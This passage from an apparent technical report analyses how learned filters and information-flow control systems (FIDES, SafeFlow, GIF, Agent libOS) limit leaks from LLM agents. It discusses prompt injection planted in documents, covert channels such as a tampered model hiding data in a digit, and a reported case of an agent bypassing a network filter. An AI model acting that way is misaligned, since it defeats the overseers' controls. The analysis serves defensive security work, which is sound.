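| GPT-2, balanced | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, strict | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama, both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT and GPT-2 caught almost the same number of toxic texts at the balanced threshold, but the certified share was 55 per cent for BERT and 90 per cent for GPT-2. BERT reached 100 per cent only at a threshold where it blocked more than half of the harmless texts. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real texts may not follow it, so an official shouldn't rely on the certified share to estimate the miss rate.

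### Is a proof about a small form worth having?

An organisation can avoid many of these difficulties by restricting the filter's input to a short form with fixed fields, because the set of possible inputs then has a compact description.

The competition's results on one long-standing task support this idea. The task involves 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and takes only five numbers as input. Engineers wrote ten requirements that cover whole ranges of these numbers, which gave 186 problems. In 2026, three tools settled all of them, with less than two minutes for each problem. They proved 139 claims and found counterexamples to the other 47, which developers could use to correct the networks.

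The harbour form without remarks is simpler still, because it has only about 5 million possible versions. Officials could run the filter on every version without needing a special verifier, which would take less than six days at a tenth of a second each. They could then prove, for example, that the filter never releases a form for any port on a restricted list.

A written rule could enforce that requirement with much less effort, and engineers could verify it with EverParse. If officials can state a requirement precisely enough to check, they can usually give it to an ordinary program, like the fixed-rule verifier in OCELOT. A learned filter is more useful for patterns that officials can't put into words, such as an unusual combination of port, depth and cranes that suggests a military operation. A proof can't show that the filter recognises those patterns correctly, because nobody has specified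 them.

Checking every possible form lets developers find every case where a retrained filter disagrees with the old version, which is hard to do by comparing them on only a month's traffic. Officials can then review all the disagreements before the new version goes into use.

A proof for a short form is therefore easy to produce and worth having, though most of the protection comes from the form itself. The relief planners will probably ask for the remarks field back. Even if officials limited it to eight words from a vocabulary of 10,000, each form could contain any of 10³² remarks, and the filter would again have to classify them by their meaning.

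## What system designs can tolerate a filter that makes mistakes?

Neither testing nor proof can show that a learned filter never misses a restricted page of prose. But an organisation can control how much harm a miss does by choosing which decisions to leave to the filter and what other checks a page must pass.

### What one miss causes

The filter in the earlier example screened a million items, of which 1,000 were restricted, and missed 1 per cent of the restricted ones. The table shows how many restricted items would leak under each of four possible roles for the filter.

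| Filter's role | Result of a miss | Restricted items that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | The item leaves | 10 |
| Veto after fixed rules | The item leaves if it also passed the rules | 4 |
| Router to human reviewers | The item leaves unread | 10, plus about 50 that reviewers wrongly approve |
| Proposer whose output trusted code checks | The proposal leaves only if it fits a fixed format | Only what the format can express |

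The figure for the veto assumes that fixed rules, such as label checks and word lists, stop 600 of the 1,000 restricted items, and that the filter misses 1 per cent of the remaining 400. It will probably miss more, because the rules stop the obvious items and those left are harder to spot. Even a filter that approved everything would leave the organisation no worse off than with its rules alone, unless officials had relaxed the rules because they trusted the filter.

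Using the filter as a router is riskier than it looks. If reviewers read only the items it flags, all the others are released without human review. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly approve 5 per cent of the 990 restricted items they receive, about 50 more will leak. The benefit is that reviewers can release harmless items that the filter would have blocked. A miss would do less harm if people read everything and the filter only marked the items that needed the most care, but reading a million items at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours.

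A model used as a proposer only suggests what to release, and ordinary code decides whether to approve it. For example, the model might read the harbour summary and suggest a depth of 11.5 metres, and the code would check that this is a number between 0 and 40 before putting it in a form. If the model proposed the remark about the berth, the code would reject it because no field accepts it. OCELOT and Minimum-Necessary Communication also leave the final decision to fixed programs. A tampered model could still hide a message in the last digit of the depth, so fixed formats and rate limits remain useful.

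None of these roles helps if data can leave by another route. According to Press Trust of India, this happened in September 2026, when an OpenAI agent got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The boundary must therefore be impossible to bypass, regardless of how releases are approved.

### Models that advise and code that decides

In Zhang's Agent libOS, a learned classifier can stop the automatic approval of an agent's permission request or send the request to a person, but it can't refuse the request for good. The classifier reports findings from a fixed list, along with its confidence, and its output has no field for "allow" or "deny". The findings can't supply a permission that the agent lacks or lower a label. A false alarm therefore takes some of a reviewer's time, and a miss leaves all the fixed checks in force. The classifier is off by default. Even when automatic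 approvals are allowed, they cover only a fixed list of low-risk operations for reading and comparing data.

If sensitive data has to go to a recipient who isn't already cleared for it, Agent libOS can request a one-time release from a person. The release specifies the sender, the recipient, the exact content and the version of every source, and it has a deadline. If the analyst approves the harbour summary and the model then adds a sentence, the approval no longer applies. The sources keep their labels, so the next summary needs its own release. A careless approval can therefore release only one page, but that page may mention the berth.

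*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes in more detail how trusted code can check a model's proposal. The paper addresses a different danger, that text from an outsider might control what an agent does, but the same mechanism could work for releases. Suppose an error log names a faulty file. A model extracts the file's name, which is still untrusted. Trusted code converts the name to a standard form, checks that the file is inside the project, and issues a *typed release*, which permits that value in one field of one action. The agent can't use that release to choose a tool, and it can't treat the word "approved" in the log as an approval.

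Santos-Grueiro tested this on 400 coding tasks. The agents completed 231 of them safely, and no unauthorised action got through. By the 3/*n* rule, 400 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.75 per cent, but only for attacks like the ones tested.

For the harbour, trusted code could issue a typed release for a depth, a number of cranes or a road rating. The code could check that each value has the right form, but it couldn't detect that the depth at a particular port is secret unless officials had written a rule about that port.

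### Labels that follow the data

Typed releases suit short values, but agents also handle whole documents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules rather than a classifier to decide what an agent may do with it.

Suppose the analyst asks an agent to look through two reports about the harbour and send the depth to a relief planner. FIDES works in four steps:

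1. *Label the data.* Each item has a list of people who may read it and a mark that shows whether an outsider could have tampered with it. The analyst and the planner may read the depth report. The analyst and a commander may read the surveillance report.
2. *Pass the labels through the model.* It is hard to tell which parts of its input a model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the strictest combination of all the labels in the conversation. If the model has read both reports, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {analyst, planner} ∩ {analyst, commander} = {analyst}.
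3. *Check each tool call.* Before the agent sends a message, a fixed program compares the recipients with the permitted readers. The planner isn't on the list, so the program blocks the message. Another rule blocks any action with serious consequences if untrusted text could have influenced the agent's choice of action.
4. *Hide values from the model.* If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES can store the data and show the model only a name, such as `report_1`. The model can tell another tool to use `report_1` without ever reading it.

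With hiding, the agent can complete the task. It asks a separate model, which has no tools, to find the depth in `report_1`, the depth report. FIDES stores the answer under a new name with the depth report's label, and the agent sends it to the planner, who is allowed to read it. The surveillance report has no effect on the message because the main model never read it.

Sometimes the agent has to know something about a hidden value before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can let the main model see that answer despite its label. This protects reasonably well against planted instructions, since an outsider can't fit an instruction into one bit, but it protects poorly against leaks, because a yes or no can reveal a secret, such as whether anybody is watching the berth.

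Costa and colleagues prove that the checks can prevent *explicit* flows, in which restricted data itself goes into a message to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The proof doesn't cover what an observer may learn from the agent's choice of actions or their timing. If the agent orders fuel for a patrol boat only when the reports mention surveillance, the order reveals the surveillance without containing any restricted text. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would cover the choice of actions, but thought it too restrictive. Once an agent had called a tool that might read something secret, it could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

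### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. In each attack, an outsider plants instructions in the data that an agent reads. The table gives the results for the language model GPT-4o. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
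|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without hidden values. After reading the records, the researchers excluded from the attack counts any cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding values reduced the number of tasks lost to the checks. FIDES, which hides values, completed 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 42 per cent for the ordinary agent with the same kind of checks. But an organisation that moved from an unprotected agent to FIDES would still complete about two-fifths fewer tasks.

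The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 6.3 per cent from hiding alone, whereas the figures for GPT-4o show a loss of 23.7 percentage points. The smaller figure may come from a different model. GPT-4o often confused the names of hidden values, and the reasoning model o1 did better, raising the share of travel tasks completed from 41 to 68 per cent. Newer models may do better still, but some losses will remain however good the model is, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid.

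The perfect record against attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from data marked as trusted. They also hid values only if they were untrusted, regardless of confidentiality. The completion rates are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a classified network, where most data has a strict confidentiality label.

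Results are worse when a model does the labelling. In *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels the requests and data that pass between cooperating agents. Fixed rules then decide whether, for example, sensitive data may go to an outside recipient, and no explanation from a model can remove a label. SafeFlow reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent and wrongly blocked 4.6 to 7.2 per cent of harmless tasks. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests, up to 32.3 per cent succeeded.

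Dai and colleagues used different benchmarks from the FIDES tests, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a fixed rule can't stop data that lacks the label that triggers it. A learned component that assigns labels can therefore cause a leak by omitting a label, even if it has no formal power to approve anything.

### Why labels spread

A system that always keeps the strictest label will eventually restrict nearly everything. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about building these ideas into the company's products, gives the example of an agent answering Alex's email. The agent reads a message from Priya with sales figures, and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. The permitted readers of its next reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco without Alex's approval. This prevents the agent from revealing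 the sales figures, but it would also block a reply that doesn't contain them, such as "Thursday suits me".

The problem grows with the number of sources. Suppose 1 per cent of an organisation's documents are secret and a model reads documents at random. A page based on 40 documents has a 33 per cent chance of getting a secret label, and a page based on 200 has an 87 per cent chance. An agent that works for days in one conversation will soon be unable to write anything for the receiving side.

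Hiding values delays this, but a model has to read forty field reports to summarize them, so somebody must still decide whether to lower the summary's label. The learned filter was meant to make that decision. Agent libOS leaves each exception to a person. Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of exceptions.

### Leaving out the sources that don't matter

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a model often doesn't need everything it has read. Their software first lets the model answer with all the documents and then checks how likely the same answer would be if the model had only the less restricted ones. If *U* measures how well the model predicts the answer *y*, the software accepts the smaller set when

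*U*(*y*, all documents) − *U*(*y*, smaller set) ≤ λ,

where λ is a small tolerance. It then discards the original answer, has the model write a new one from the smaller set, and gives the new answer that set's label.

The method is safe because it rewrites the answer. If the software wrongly decides that the surveillance report didn't matter, the new harbour summary will lack the remark about the berth, because the model that wrote it never received that report. The mistake makes the summary less useful but doesn't put restricted text into it, which is rare when a learned component misjudges relevance.

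A small leak remains because the decision to accept the smaller set depends on the restricted reports. If the planners can see whether a summary arrives, they can infer from its arrival that the restricted reports made little difference. Each such observation can reveal up to one bit.

One test used questions about pairs of news articles, one trustworthy and one not. A version of the system with a small Llama 2 model found a better label in 57 per cent of the cases where one was possible, but in 23 per cent of those improvements it had dropped an article that the answer needed. On 40 invented conversations with an AI agent, Siddiqui and colleagues report that the system gave a more permissive label than a simpler method did in over 85 per cent of cases, presumably counting only the 20 conversations where a better label was possible.

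The method can't help if the useful facts appear only in restricted documents. If the surveillance report is the only source for the depth, the new summary won't include the depth, and releasing that number still requires downgrading.

### Measuring how much each passage matters

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, try to measure how strongly each passage in a model's input affects what it writes. A model represents a passage as a long list of numbers. GIF calculates how far the probabilities of the model's next word would move if those numbers changed slightly. Let τ be the size of the changes, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the strength of the effect in different directions. The passage's score in bits is

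½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ).

A passage with no effect scores 0. A passage with an effect in only one direction, with τλ = 3, scores ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. In the paper's main example, a job applicant plants an instruction in a CV telling the model to recommend the applicant at a high salary. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the model's recommendation, while the employer's hiring criteria score 27.

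A computer-checked proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the score doesn't underestimate information flow as the changes become very small. This is much weaker than a limit on leakage, because an official wants to know about large changes, such as what would happen if the report had said "busy" instead of "empty". Štorek and colleagues use the scores only to rank passages, since the scores aren't calibrated well enough to compare with a fixed limit in bits.

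The researchers tested GIF's ranking on records of AI agents at work, some of which had followed planted instructions or disclosed private information. For each record, they calculated what share of the 50 most influential words or word parts belonged to the planted text or private data. They measured how often a record with a violation had a higher share than one without. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. GIF reached 91 and 92 per cent on two collections of planted instructions, but only 75 per cent on private information.

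The last figure matters most for releasing data, and it is poor. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly stopped 10 per cent of harmless records would miss about 63 per cent of the leaks. A threshold with the same error rate on harmless records would miss about a quarter of the planted instructions. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers already knew which words were private.

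Influence alone can't show whether a release is allowed, since some information, such as the depth of the harbour, should influence the summary. Štorek and colleagues therefore used a language model as the downgrader. It received the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three most influential passages, and answered "allow" or "deny". Its score on every measure of detection was between 0.97 and 1.22 times that of the same model given the full record. On the two collections of planted instructions, it needed about a third as much text. The weakest model improved the most, probably because it no longer had to find the important passage in a long record.

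These ratios show that GIF reduces the resources needed for checking, but not that the downgrader is reliable enough to release data by itself, because a result close to the full-record judge's includes a similar number of mistakes. GIF might be more useful as an aid to human reviewers. A reviewer who doesn't recognise the remark about the berth as sensitive might do so if the software showed that it came mainly from a surveillance report.

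### Who can influence a release?

A downgrader is especially dangerous if an attacker can influence its decisions. Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed in 2001, guards against this by requiring that an active attacker learn no more than a passive one.

Microsoft gives a rule of this kind for an agent that posts messages to a group. If no untrusted text could have influenced the agent's decision to post, the agent may post the message even if some members couldn't previously read the information in it. If untrusted text could have influenced the decision, the agent may post only if every member is already allowed to read the information. Otherwise it must ask the user and list the people who would gain access.

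This rule stops an outsider from planting an instruction that makes the agent publish a secret, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If all forty field reports come from trusted sources, the agent can send the remark about the harbour berth to the relief planners, because the release counts as what the user intended. The rule wouldn't stop a disloyal analyst either. FIDES can also require every recipient to be a permitted reader, which would block the remark but also rule out any downgrading.

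A language model acting as the downgrader has trouble meeting the condition. GIF gives it the most influential passages, and an outsider who has planted text in a field report may have written one of them. The outsider could then influence the decision directly. It would be safer to give the downgrader only text from trusted sources and send everything else to a person or a fixed rule, though this would leave many pages without an automatic decision.

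### How much does a second filter help?

If each of two filters misses 1 per cent of restricted pages, the chance that both miss the same page is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses).

If the two filters' mistakes are independent, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of restricted items. If B misses half of the items that A misses, both miss 1% × 50% = 0.5%. Of the 1,000 restricted items in the earlier example, one filter releases 10. Two independent filters would release, on average, one item in every ten such batches, and two filters that share half their misses would release five in every batch.

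Even a correlation of 0.01 between the misses, too small for most tests to detect, would roughly double the joint miss rate from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent.

The second filter also adds false alarms. If an item must pass both filters, and each independently blocks 1 per cent of harmless items, the number of harmless items blocked rises from 9,990 to about 19,900. Reviewers would need over 1,000 hours to check all the blocked items.

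Two models trained on similar data are unlikely to be independent. Štorek and colleagues found that a very small model from the Qwen family could replace a model 200 times its size, from a different developer, in calculating which passages were influential, and the accuracy of the final decisions changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that quite different models respond to text in similar ways, but it is only indirect evidence because it concerns the passages that affect a model, not the secrets that a filter misses. More direct evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who tested Anthropic's filters on attacks and found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe.

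Shared training labels are a more serious problem, because two filters trained on the same reviewers' decisions will probably both release whatever those reviewers missed.

An organisation can measure the overlap by running filter B on the pages that filter A missed. In a test with 3,000 restricted pages, A would miss about 30. If B also missed 15 of them, adding B would only halve the number of leaks. If B caught all 30, by the 3/*n* rule B could still miss up to 10 per cent of the pages A misses, so the joint miss rate could be as high as 0.1 per cent. To support a claim that the joint miss rate is at most 0.01 per cent, the organisation would need to test about 30,000 restricted pages, and B would have to catch all of the roughly 300 that A missed.

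Officials already ask for independent filters in guards, and the best way to get them is to combine filters that fail for different reasons. A text classifier may miss the remark about the berth because the words are harmless. A system that tracks labels would flag it because the model had read a classified surveillance report. But if somebody had wrongly marked that report as unclassified, label tracking would miss the remark, and only a check on the text could catch it. Label tracking flags too many pages to block them all, so an organisation could release pages that pass both checks and send the rest to reviewers, along with the source passages that most influenced each page.
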